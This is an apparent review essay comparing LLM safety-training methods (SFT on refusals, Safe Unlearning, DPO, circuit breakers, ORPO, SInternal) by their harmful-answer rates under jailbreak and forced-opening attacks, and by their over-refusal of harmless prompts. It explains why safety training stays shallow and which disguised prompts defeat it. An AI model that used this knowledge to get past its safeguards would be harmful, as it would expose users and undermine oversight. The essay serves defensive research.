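SFT on refusals and Safe Unlearning each worked about as well on new questions as on the questions used in training, but Safe Unlearning held up much better against attack prompts. Under manual attacks, the SFT model gave harmful answers to 56.0 percent of its training questions and 54.3 percent of the new ones. For Safe Unlearning, the rates were 0.1 and 0.8 percent. In the original model, the activations for plain harmful questions lie close together, but adding an attack prompt moves them elsewhere, so a model that has learned to refuse the plain questions may not refuse the disguised ones.

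Mistral 7B showed the same pattern under manual attacks, with rates of 74.2 percent at baseline, 27.3 percent after SFT and 1.7 percent after Safe Unlearning. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 40, 23 and 23 percent of the manual attacks after SFT, but to less than 1 percent after Safe Unlearning. The penalty's advantage therefore holds across a tenfold range of model size, but the largest of these models is far smaller than frontier systems.

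### How improbable does a harmful answer have to become?

Zhang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of harmful answers, which shows how surprising a model finds a text. For an answer h of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) log p(h | x))

A perplexity of 2 means the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 on average (geometric mean). Llama's perplexity on harmful answers to the unseen questions was 1.71 at baseline and 1.74 after SFT, so imitating refusals left the harmful text almost exactly as likely as before. Perplexity rose to 589,000 after Safe Unlearning and 1.76 million after circuit breakers.

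The two versions of DPO differ just as sharply. Perplexity rose only to 2.2 with a large β but to 855,000 with a small β, because a small β lowers the harmful answer's probability for longer. On the training questions, the large-β version raised perplexity from 1.80 to 2.71, which lowers the average token probability from 0.56 to 0.37. This makes a 300-token answer about 10⁵³ times less probable. DPO's weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, so by then it is practically zero. Training has therefore stopped lowering the answer's probability, even though each word is still fairly likely given the words before it.

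Both versions of DPO reduced harmful answers to plain questions to zero, but the large-β version still gave harmful answers to 24.1 percent of the manual attacks, compared with 0.2 percent for the small-β version. The same training data and loss can therefore produce weak or strong suppression, depending on β.

Perplexity averages the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, so a minority of extremely improbable tokens can raise it enormously, and it doesn't show where they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore marked the probability of every token in a harmful answer to one unseen question. After Safe Unlearning, almost every specific harmful step had become improbable, not just the opening. The results for forced openings point the same way, since every penalty sharply reduced the harmful-answer rate and SFT didn't change it.

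### Circuit breakers act on activations

RMU and circuit breakers don't directly lower the probability of words. RMU trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble a random vector. Circuit breakers push those activations to a right angle with their original values, while keeping the activations on harmless text where they were:

L(circuit breakers) = α max(0, cos(a, a′)) + ‖b − b′‖

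The original model's activation on harmful text is a, and the activation in the model under training is a′. The corresponding activations on harmless text are b and b′, and α sets the balance between the terms. If a is (3, 1) and a′ is (−1, 3), they are at a right angle, so the first term is zero.

Circuit breakers count as a penalty too, because they made harmful answers as improbable as Safe Unlearning did, even though their loss doesn't contain word probabilities. The model often responds to attacks with meaningless tokens instead of a refusal, so the spread to unseen questions doesn't require the model to have learned a general habit of refusing. It does require unseen harmful answers to produce activations similar to those of the training answers, either because they share a harmful meaning or because they share phrases.

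### Does caution explain the wider reach?

Some of Safe Unlearning's effect on Llama must come from greater caution. If that caution had added refusals at the same rate to harmful and harmless requests, the harmful-answer rate under manual attacks would have fallen from 67.8 percent to about 50 percent. It fell to 0.8 percent, so by this rough estimate, indiscriminate caution would account for only about a quarter of the drop.

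For circuit breakers, caution explains even less, since over-refusal hardly rose. The model also scored 6.79 out of 10 for ordinary conversation, compared with 6.74 at baseline, so it was not answering harmless users with nonsense. Mistral refused 7.2 percent of the harmless prompts after Safe Unlearning and 10.0 percent after circuit breakers, whereas Llama refused more after Safe Unlearning. How much over-refusal increases therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

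Zhang and colleagues also asked 100 harmless questions about topics close to the unlearned material. For example, the training data included a request about stealing card details from cash machines, and a test question asked how cash machines work. Llama gave detailed, useful answers to 97 percent of these questions and Mistral to 99 percent, so the penalty did not suppress whole topics. Llama did much worse on the alarming-sounding prompts, which suggests that it had become sensitive to alarming words, a surface cue.

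Blanket caution does occur, however. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B against a pool of attacks that they kept updating, using a penalty on harmful completions together with a push towards refusals. They tested the model repeatedly during training:

| Training step | Harmful-answer rate, fixed attacks | Safe prompts refused |
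|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% |

At steps 50 and 100 the model looked safe only because it refused everything. As it began to answer harmless prompts again, harmful answers returned. When Lan and colleagues generated new attacks against the later checkpoints, the harmful-answer rate was 41.5 percent at step 250 and 61.3 percent at step 500. They also found a direction that controls refusal at the late checkpoints, but using it to restore refusals made the model refuse more safe prompts too. In this model, at least, the direction acted more as a general control on refusal than as a detector of harm.

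### Shared harm, shared steps or shared form?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect partly to the steps and openings that harmful answers share, which fits the shared-form account. They also cite the clustering of harmful answers in activation space, which suggests a concept of harm but could also come from form.

The evidence for clustering is a t-SNE plot of the original Llama model's activations at the last token of each answer, with the question left out. t-SNE draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless answers formed separate groups. But the harmless answers were replies to harmless questions, so the groups also differ in subject and vocabulary, and perhaps in style. Comparisons of harmful with harmless prompts have the same weakness, so probes trained on them often learned phrasing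 instead of harm. A better test would match harmful instructions with harmless ones on similar subjects and in the same format.

The training questions also limit what the ripple effect shows. Zhang and colleagues split one set of requests at random, so the training half included questions about weapons and poisoning as well as theft and fraud. Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not train only on theft and then test on bombs. The test questions were new, but most of the kinds of harm they covered probably also appeared in training.

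Zhang and colleagues also tested wider transfer by running one type of automated attack on the Llama model after Safe Unlearning. They used 15 questions from each of 16 risk categories in AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Many failures involved subtle harms, such as a request to sort people's profiles by nationality. Others involved requests that are harmful only in some contexts, such as building a chemical sprayer.

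The shared-form account explains one group of failures better than the other. An answer that sorts profiles contains no criminal steps, so we would expect a penalty on such steps to miss it. But instructions for a sprayer contain exactly the numbered steps that the penalty is supposed to suppress. If the penalty worked only through form, the model should have been less likely to write them. It wrote them anyway, which suggests that suppression also depends on whether the model treats the request as harmful. This is weak evidence, because the sprayer is a single example and the paper doesn't sort failures by answer format.

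### Training three pretrained models to refuse

Llama 3.1 8B and the other chat models in the ripple experiments had already had safety training, so the penalty may have strengthened something they had already learned. Nguyen and colleagues started from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They trained each model in three ways: SFT on example answers, SFT on answers that first explain why a request is safe or harmful, and ORPO, the only one with a penalty.

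They tested the models on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which combines plain harmful requests with six classes of attack. The last column gives over-refusal on the 250 harmless prompts that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak harmful-answer rate | StrongREJECT harmful-answer rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
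| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
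| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

In Llama and Qwen, ORPO produced fewer harmful answers than SFT and also refused far fewer harmless prompts, so extra caution can't explain its advantage. In Gemma, the difference in over-refusal was within the margin of error. Adding reasoning to SFT helped greatly on StrongREJECT but hardly at all on WildJailbreak, apart from a modest gain in Gemma, so imitation can look weak or strong depending on the benchmark.

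The comparison between SFT and ORPO varied the data as well as the training objective, although Nguyen and colleagues describe only the objective as varying. Both versions of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the researchers matched the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts with the original dataset and obtained 11,179 training examples. ORPO therefore had about 2.8 times as many safety examples as SFT, and they appear to make up all of its data, compared with a fifth of SFT's. Some of ORPO's advantage could come from the additional safety data.

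Without steering, Llama answered 35.5 percent of 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly after SFT and 28.5 percent after ORPO, while guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. A model that has become worse at answering questions in general may also write fewer usable harmful answers. To isolate the effect of the penalty, researchers could run SFT on only the preferred answers from the ORPO pairs, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with toxic text.

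Nguyen and colleagues also compared the refusal directions from each method. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma, for example, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 in the later layers. ORPO's direction didn't stand out, though we might expect it to if the penalty worked through a different mechanism from imitation.

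The similarity could have less interesting explanations. The researchers set ORPO's penalty strength to 0.1, so its loss consists largely of ordinary SFT. Gemma and Qwen, the models with reasoning, start their answers by reasoning for both harmful and harmless requests, so activations at the end of the prompt come before the reasoning rather than immediately before a refusal. Finally, a refusal direction describes how a model responds to prompts, and the penalty might act on the harmful completion without changing that direction much.

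### Some penalties spread further than others

ORPO looks strong in that comparison, but *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) reports that its safety generalizes worst of four methods that learn from preferences. The other three are DPO; KTO, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad; and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own answers using a separate reward model. All four started from the same model, the original LLaMA 7B after SFT on general instructions.

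Janiak and colleagues took their safety training data from PKU-SafeRLHF, which gives two answers to each prompt, and selected the examples in which one answer was labelled safe and the other unsafe. They tested the models on further prompts from that dataset and on two other safety datasets. The table shows the harmful-answer rates, as judged by Llama 3.1 70B, at a setting that makes the models' answers nearly deterministic.

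| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The four methods differ by at most six points on familiar prompts but range from 0.4 to 50.1 percent on DataAdvisor, so good results on familiar data are a poor guide to how far a penalty generalizes. At this setting, no method refused more than about 2 percent of ordinary harmless prompts, although those prompts were not chosen to sound alarming.

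Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's effects spread less because of the SFT term in its loss. This fits the loss itself, which often pushes much harder towards the refusal than against the harmful completion. It also resolves the apparent conflict with Nguyen and colleagues, who compared ORPO with imitation, whereas Janiak and colleagues compared it with stronger penalties.

The table can't show how much better a penalty is than imitated refusals, because the model in its first row never saw any safety data. Reinforcement learning can penalize only the harmful answers that a model writes, and this model wrote them often, so PPO had plenty to penalize. When Janiak and colleagues used PPO's reward model only to pick the best of 16 answers from the general SFT model, without further training, the rate on DataAdvisor was still 88.1 percent. Selection alone could not have produced PPO's improvement,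 because safe answers were too rare to select.

### Scoring the answer at OpenAI

The experiments so far used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues tested something closer to frontier systems. They trained two versions of a model with a set-up like that of OpenAI's o4-mini, using the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training for both. One version learned when to refuse, while the other was trained with safe-completions, whose reward multiplies the answer's safety score by its helpfulness score.

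During SFT, the safe-completion model learned to choose among a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, worse violations brought larger penalties. Yuan and colleagues then tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded the answers and sorted the prompts by apparent intent.

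The two models were about equally safe on clearly malicious prompts and on harmless ones. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Its remaining failures were less severe, and its safe answers were more helpful. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 gave broadly the same results, although those two models differ in many other ways.

Both versions were trained with reinforcement learning, and refusal training can also penalize harmful answers, because it rewards the model for correctly refusing. The experiment therefore compares two ways of deciding what to reward, not a penalty with pure imitation. The gain appeared where the wording of the request gives the least sign of danger, as we would expect if scoring the answer makes the model rely less on cues in the request. This gain doesn't show that the model applied a general concept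 of harm, because each training prompt came with a written policy for its category, and the test covered similar categories, such as illicit behaviour, sexual content and privacy. OpenAI was also evaluating its own method.

### Safer answers from learning to judge them

A model can also become safer without being penalized for harmful answers or trained to imitate refusals. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three open reasoning models only to judge whether answers were safe. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. They have 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and had little prior safety training.

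The method, called SInternal, has three steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of about 4,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful.
2. A stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, checks the answers against a list of safety rules and writes a critique that ends in a verdict of safe or unsafe.
3. The first model trains on about 6,000 of these examples to produce the critique and verdict when it sees the prompt, the answer and the rules.

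The harmful answer appears only as text to judge, so the loss never directly raises or lowers its probability. The table compares SInternal for the 14-billion-parameter model with STAR-1, a form of SFT in which the model imitates safe answers and reasoning about safety rules. It also shows the results of adding reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded safe answers to harmful prompts and safe, helpful answers to harmless ones. Fortress is another set of disguised harmful requests. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model answered in full.

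| Training | StrongREJECT harmful-answer rate | Fortress harmful-answer rate | WildJailbreak harmful-answer rate | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 52.6% | 44.4% | 95.6% |
| STAR-1 | 0.6% | 28.2% | 18.4% | 94.0% |
| SInternal | 0.6% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 98.0% |
| GRPO only | 0.0% | 12.2% | 4.4% | 99.2% |
| STAR-1, then GRPO | 0.0% | 7.8% | 3.6% | 96.0% |
| SInternal, then GRPO | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

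GRPO alone, which can penalize harmful answers, beat imitation on both sets of disguised requests and did not make the model more cautious with harmless requests. This is direct evidence that a signal about the model's own answers reaches further than imitation, though GRPO also trained on more data. SInternal also beat imitation, even though it never trained the model to answer a request. Its gain on Fortress is better evidence of transfer than its WildJailbreak result, because 2,000 of its training prompts came from WildJailbreak.

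The shared-form account can't easily explain SInternal's results. SInternal's training text consists of critiques and verdicts, which don't have the openings or lists of steps found in harmful answers, and it contains no refusals for the model to copy. Something the model learned by judging harm must have affected what it wrote. We would expect this if judging and answering draw on the same representation of harm, but the training may instead have taught the model a habit of checking.

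Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for such a habit by having GPT-4o read the models' reasoning under attack. After SInternal, the model checked the safety of its own response in 50.4 percent of cases, compared with 16.0 percent before training and 28.4 percent after STAR-1. When it checked, its answer was safe 99.2 percent of the time. Overall, 78.8 percent of its answers were safe, up from 30.4 percent before training. The checks GPT-4o found do not account for the whole gain. Subtracting the cases with a check shows that about 58 percent of the remaining answers were safe, compared with about 17 percent before training. Either the training also changed answers directly, or GPT-4o missed some of the checks.

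Training on critiques reduced harmful answers more than training on verdicts. Verdicts alone lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's harmful-answer rate on Fortress only from 52.6 to 46.8 percent, while critiques without verdicts lowered it to 18.8 percent. Labels of safe and unsafe were therefore not enough for broad transfer, and training had to include the reasons an answer was harmful.

Training on safe answers didn't reliably teach the models to judge them. The researchers measured judgement with an F1 score, which combines the share of cases a judge catches with the share of its positive calls that are right. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.1 before training, 53.9 after STAR-1 and 89.3 after SInternal, while random guessing scored 60.4. Some of SInternal's improvement may only reflect learning to agree with Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote the training critiques and supplied the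 correct labels for this test. That doesn't explain the drop after STAR-1, which shows that a model can learn to give safer answers while becoming worse at recognizing unsafe ones.

The transfer also has limits. On a benchmark of attacks that target the model's reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 90 percent of the time after SInternal, compared with 100 percent both before training and after STAR-1. Adding GRPO lowered the rate to 62 percent.

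## When does safety training pick up surface cues instead?

Penalized models usually gave fewer harmful answers than models trained only to imitate refusals, but some still failed on plainly worded harmful requests. In the toy model of shared features, training lowers the weight of everything its examples have in common, which may explain these failures. Harm is only one such feature. The rejected answers may also share a style, the refusals an opening and the requests certain words, and all the examples may come from ordinary chat. Depending on the case, the fault lies in the penalty, the data or the test that researchers use to check the result.

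### Preferred and rejected answers in different styles

To build preference pairs cheaply, developers often have a stronger model write the preferred answers and take the rejected ones from the model they are training. The two answers then differ in vocabulary, tone and length as well as safety. DPO's loss depends only on how much training has widened the log-probability gap between them, so a model can lower it by moving towards one style and away from the other.

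Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, measured the effect in six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. After SFT on general and safety data, each model went through DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts. Only the source of the answers changed:

- **Own answers:** the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model picked the best and the worst.
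- **GPT-4o and own:** GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the model wrote the rejected one.
- **Dataset and own:** the preferred answer came from an existing safety dataset and the model wrote the rejected one.
- **Dataset only:** both answers came from the dataset, with human labels.

The table gives the harmful-answer rate on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

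| Model | Own answers | GPT-4o and own | Dataset and own | Dataset only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 53% | 51% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 56% | 64% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1% | 30% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3% | 52% | 56% | 25% |
| Qwen2 7B | 27% | 66% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 66% | 68% | 41% |

Training on the model's own answers gave the lowest rate in all six models, averaging 14 percent against 54 percent for the GPT-4o pairs. Preferred answers from the dataset did just as badly, so the quality of GPT-4o's answers is not the problem. The last two columns share the same preferred answers, but swapping the dataset's rejected answers for the model's own raised the average from 26 to 57 percent. The damage therefore comes from the combination of preferred and rejected answers. It was specific to safety. When the researchers built pairs for general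 prompts in the same ways, scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

The training loss for the GPT-4o pairs dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, while the loss for the model's own answers stayed fairly high and fell slowly. With β = 0.1, the value in this experiment, the loss falls below 0.01 once the gap m reaches 50. If the rejected answer has 200 tokens, the model can reach that gap by making each token 22 percent less likely, which a slight shift of style could achieve. Training can therefore nearly stop before any harmful sentence becomes improbable.

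Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, preferred answers mostly scored near 1 and rejected ones near 0, with almost no overlap, while the scores for the model's own answers overlapped a good deal. Across all the models and datasets, harmful answers were rarest when the classifier separated preferred from rejected answers moderately well. When it could hardly separate them, the pairs probably contained too little information about safety to be useful.

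The researchers conclude that easy pairs let a model exploit superficial patterns. The classifier's success alone can't establish this, because a refusal is also easy to tell from a harmful answer by its content, and a classifier uses whichever cue is easiest, as the probes that sorted prompts by phrasing did. Attempts to identify the cue failed. The harmful-answer rate was 51 percent originally, 49 percent when the average lengths of the two answers were matched, 60 percent when list symbols and stray formatting were removed, and 53 percent when only pairs with equally relevant answers were kept.

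Another possible cause is that the model's own answers in the GPT-4o pairs were not checked for harm. The model had already seen 50,000 safety examples, so some of its answers were probably safe, and DPO would then have penalized safe answers for their style. When a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool of models, the average rate was 28 percent with 6 models and 22 percent with 11, compared with 54 percent for the unchecked pairs. Zhang and colleagues' DPO pairs also mixed two models' answers, yet they worked on plain questions, perhaps because the rejected answers came from an uncensored model and the trained model was already fairly safe. A difference in style between the answers therefore doesn't always make a penalty ineffective, but it seems to do the most damage when the rejected answers aren't reliably harmful.

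So the main fault is in the data, although DPO contributes by rewarding any increase in the likelihood gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The best fix was having the model write both answers and then ranking them for safety, but the two Qwen models still answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

### Why training changes the opening more than the rest

Qi and colleagues called safety training "shallow" because it greatly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer but changes later ones little. This change can be measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues compared the safety-trained and pretrained versions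 of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and found a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 later.

Their explanation is that the training signal weakens over the course of the answer. Every later token depends on the early ones, so the loss on later tokens also adjusts how the model handles the opening, while the last token contributes only to its own loss term. The signal for a late token also passes through a longer context, which dilutes it.

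To find where safety training was unfinished, Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured" tokens, which get a higher probability from the pretrained model than from the safety-trained one. On harmful requests with a forced opening, there were about 45 at the first positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 on harmless requests. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. These counts are weak evidence of unfinished training, because each model's probabilities add up to one, so any two models that differ must have such tokens. The count was also highest at the start, where training had changed the model most.

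A better argument for the account comes from an experiment that exaggerated the difference between the two models at every token as Llama 3.1 8B wrote its answer. The harmful-answer rate for forced openings fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and scores on general tests barely changed. Safety training had evidently shifted the later tokens in a useful direction, but not far enough.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. A pretrained model already continues a refusal confidently once it has begun, so training on the later tokens of an example refusal changes the model little. In the formula for the last layer, the push on the correct token's score is 1 minus that token's probability. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.95, the push is 0.95 on the first word and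 0.05 on the later one, which is 19 times weaker. The same holds for the harmful completion in a DPO pair, whose later words are also predictable once the answer has begun.

Lyu and colleagues state this as a theorem. Suppose the pretrained model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε after some position. Then the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how quickly the model's raw scores can change with its weights. SFT and DPO therefore mainly change the opening of the answer.

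Real models meet the condition only loosely. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the average probability of the next token in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The proof also caps the total amount of training, so it describes where training acts first and doesn't rule out deeper effects later. Safe Unlearning is something of a counterexample, because its penalty kept pushing on harmful steps and made them improbable throughout an answer.

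### Repairs for shallow training

Qi and colleagues proposed training models on responses that begin harmfully and then refuse, so that the models learn to recover. Bach and colleagues tested this method on Llama 2 7B Chat. It lowered the rate of harmful answers from 23.0 to 0.8 percent when the opening was forced, and from 51.0 to 1.6 percent under one type of automated attack.

Lyu and colleagues found that the protection spread unevenly across attacks. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat in three ways, each time mixing in harmless data. The first version learned to imitate ordinary refusals, the second used Qi and colleagues' repair, and the third learned to return to a refusal from the point in an answer where it was most likely to turn harmful. The table gives harmful-answer rates under the weakest and the strongest version of each class of attack.

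| Fine-tuning | Attacks on the start of the answer | Attacks further into the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% to 84.3% | 76.6% to 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 3.8% to 20.9% | 18.4% to 34.3% |
| Refusals from the riskiest point | 6.5% to 21.2% | 2.7% to 5.9% |

Training models to recover from harmful starts helped most against attacks on the start of the answer, and only training that covered the whole answer also gave good protection later in the answer. As the surface-level explanation predicts, the models learned to recover mainly where the training examples had shown recovery. But the broader training also reduced harmful answers under four automated attacks that it had not used, from 0.5–34.5 percent in the original chat model to 2.5 percent or less.

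None of the three versions used a penalty, so a penalty isn't needed to make safety training deeper. Safety training is shallow mostly because of its data, since ordinary examples never show an answer that begins badly and recovers. The usual test misses this problem because a model that reliably refuses plain requests never starts a harmful answer from which it would have to recover.

Bach and colleagues' repair lowers the scores of tokens the base model favours on harmful requests during training. Under forced openings, the harmful-answer rate fell from 90.1 to 14.8 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.1 to 16.4 percent in Qwen3 8B, but only from 85.9 to 44.3 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. They credit part of the improvement in Qwen3, a reasoning model, to deliberate reasoning about safety, which rose from 38 to 60 percent of its answers after the repair. But 85 percent of the answers with such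 reasoning were safe, compared with 82 percent of those without it, so the reasoning may have contributed little.

Newer training methods can move the effect beyond the first tokens, but standard ones have not. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. In its design, the model writes an assessment of the conversation, commits to a decision and then replies. The difference between the versions with and without safety training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, although training had also made the reply somewhat more robust. The design therefore moves much of the protection to a later point instead of spreading it over the whole answer. Most of these results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far they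 apply to frontier systems.

### Trigger words and over-refusal

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts, can reveal which cue a model uses. If the model refuses only harmless prompts that sound alarming, that suggests it is sensitive to words. If it refuses ordinary prompts as well, that suggests blanket caution.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each request and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally and retrieve them. An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.6 percent of these rewritten requests before supervised fine-tuning on refusals and 71.4 percent afterward, even though ordinary harmless examples carried 80 percent of the weight in the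 loss.

The researchers then reworded the remainders in three stages, each further from the original. At the last stage, where a prompt might only ask how to obtain documents safely in an office, the model still refused 45.4 percent. The association therefore extends beyond exact words to the subject of the request, but it does not track harm. Activations in a fine-tuned Llama 2 are consistent with this, since the harmless questions it refused lay closer to the remainders than those it answered. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that in Qwen2.5 1.5B, refusal begins spreading to harmless prompts early in fine-tuning.

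To break the association, Xue and colleagues trained the model to answer harmless prompts made from the remainders. They used 248 of them, against about 22,000 general instructions in the standard recipe. The results for the uncensored Llama 3 8B were:

| Test | Before training | With general harmless data | With matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
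| Ordinary chat questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts not refused | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

With general harmless data, the model refused nearly all arithmetic problems, showing blanket caution. The matched data almost eliminated these refusals, but the model still refused 59 percent of the alarming prompts, so a narrower sensitivity to surface cues remained. The paper states that its method reduced over-refusal below its level before training, but its own results show an increase on every test.

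The test behind the last row of the table can be misleading. Xue and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain stock phrases, and counted every other answer to a harmful prompt as a successful attack. In *More is Less*, Mistral 7B v0.3 avoided the stock phrases on 68 percent of harmful requests after training on its own answers, but GPT-4o judged only 3 percent of its answers harmful. Counting phrases also rewards a model for using the stock phrases that a surface-level solution would learn.

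The trigger problem starts in the data and doesn't depend on a penalty, since these models only imitated refusals. A penalty doesn't remove it either. For example, Llama's over-refusal rose after DPO with a small β. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, examined how both kinds of training change Llama 3.1 8B's activations. One dominant direction governed refusal in general. Smaller ones responded to surface cues in the prompt, such as role-play, hypothetical framing or particular words, and some of them strengthened or weakened the dominant direction.

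### Refusals from a template

Refusals are more repetitive than other answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, compared the answers in three safety datasets with 100,000 general ones. Only 4.8, 10.3 and 15.2 percent of two-word sequences were distinct in the safety datasets, compared with 20.5 percent in the general answers. Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained on diverse harmful requests with nearly identical answers memorizes the template and then uses it too readily.

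They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures with more and more safety data and counted refusals of harmless prompts:

| Share of safety data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 63% | 74% | 79% | 84% | 81% | 97% |

The trend is clear, but it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Adding safety data also adds refusals, and a model that sees more refusals would probably refuse more often even if their wording varied. A rate of 63 percent without any safety data is suspiciously high, so something other than the safety data must account for most of the problem. A better experiment would keep the number of refusals fixed and vary only how repetitive they are.

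Liu and colleagues' fix is an extra loss term. The model trained with it properly answered 86 percent of one set of harmless prompts, up from 51 percent. It is unclear why the term works, because the paper describes it as preventing the model's activations from varying along only a few directions, but the formula given rewards that pattern.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the template. It separates the statement of refusal in a safety answer from the explanation, and reports that the statement contributes significantly to over-refusal. Formulaic prefaces made models more sensitive to superficial cues even without an explicit refusal. This suggests varied answers explaining the problem could help, which fits the earlier finding that critiques transferred better than bare verdicts. Single words in the prompt also matter, and *Which Words a Model Fears*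 (2026) measures how strongly each one pushes a model towards refusing.

### Safe answers that refusal training fails to bring out

In over-refusal, surface cues cause a model to refuse harmless requests. The reverse failure occurs when a model answers a harmful request that lacks the familiar cues. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can't understand such requests or whether refusal training doesn't make use of what they know. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 5,000 harmful requests with direct refusals and 30,000 helpful examples.

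The 8B model gave harmful answers to only 3.5 percent of plain harmful requests, but to an average of 61 percent across four kinds of disguised request. When the researchers had the model write several answers to each prompt and counted only the best one, this average fell to 38 percent with 8 answers and 18 percent with 64. They conclude that the model knows enough about safety, but that training on direct refusals teaches it a shortcut that doesn't draw on this knowledge.

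Sampling is a lenient test for knowledge. A model that gave a safe answer only 5 percent of the time would produce at least one safe answer in 64 attempts on 96 percent of prompts. An answer could also be safe because it was confused or off topic, not because the model recognized harm. Still, the results show that after refusal training, the model could give safe answers to many prompts where its most likely answer was harmful. Persuasive prompts were the most resistant kind of disguise, and 64 attempts at these produced no safe answer 32 percent of the time.

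The activations support the shortcut explanation more directly. After refusal training, plain harmful requests were well separated from helpful ones, but disguised requests were mixed in with the helpful ones. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't reliably help. When the researchers increased the harmful training requests from 800 to 5,000, the 8B model's harmful-answer rate rose for three of the four kinds of disguise, while the 70B model's fell for three.

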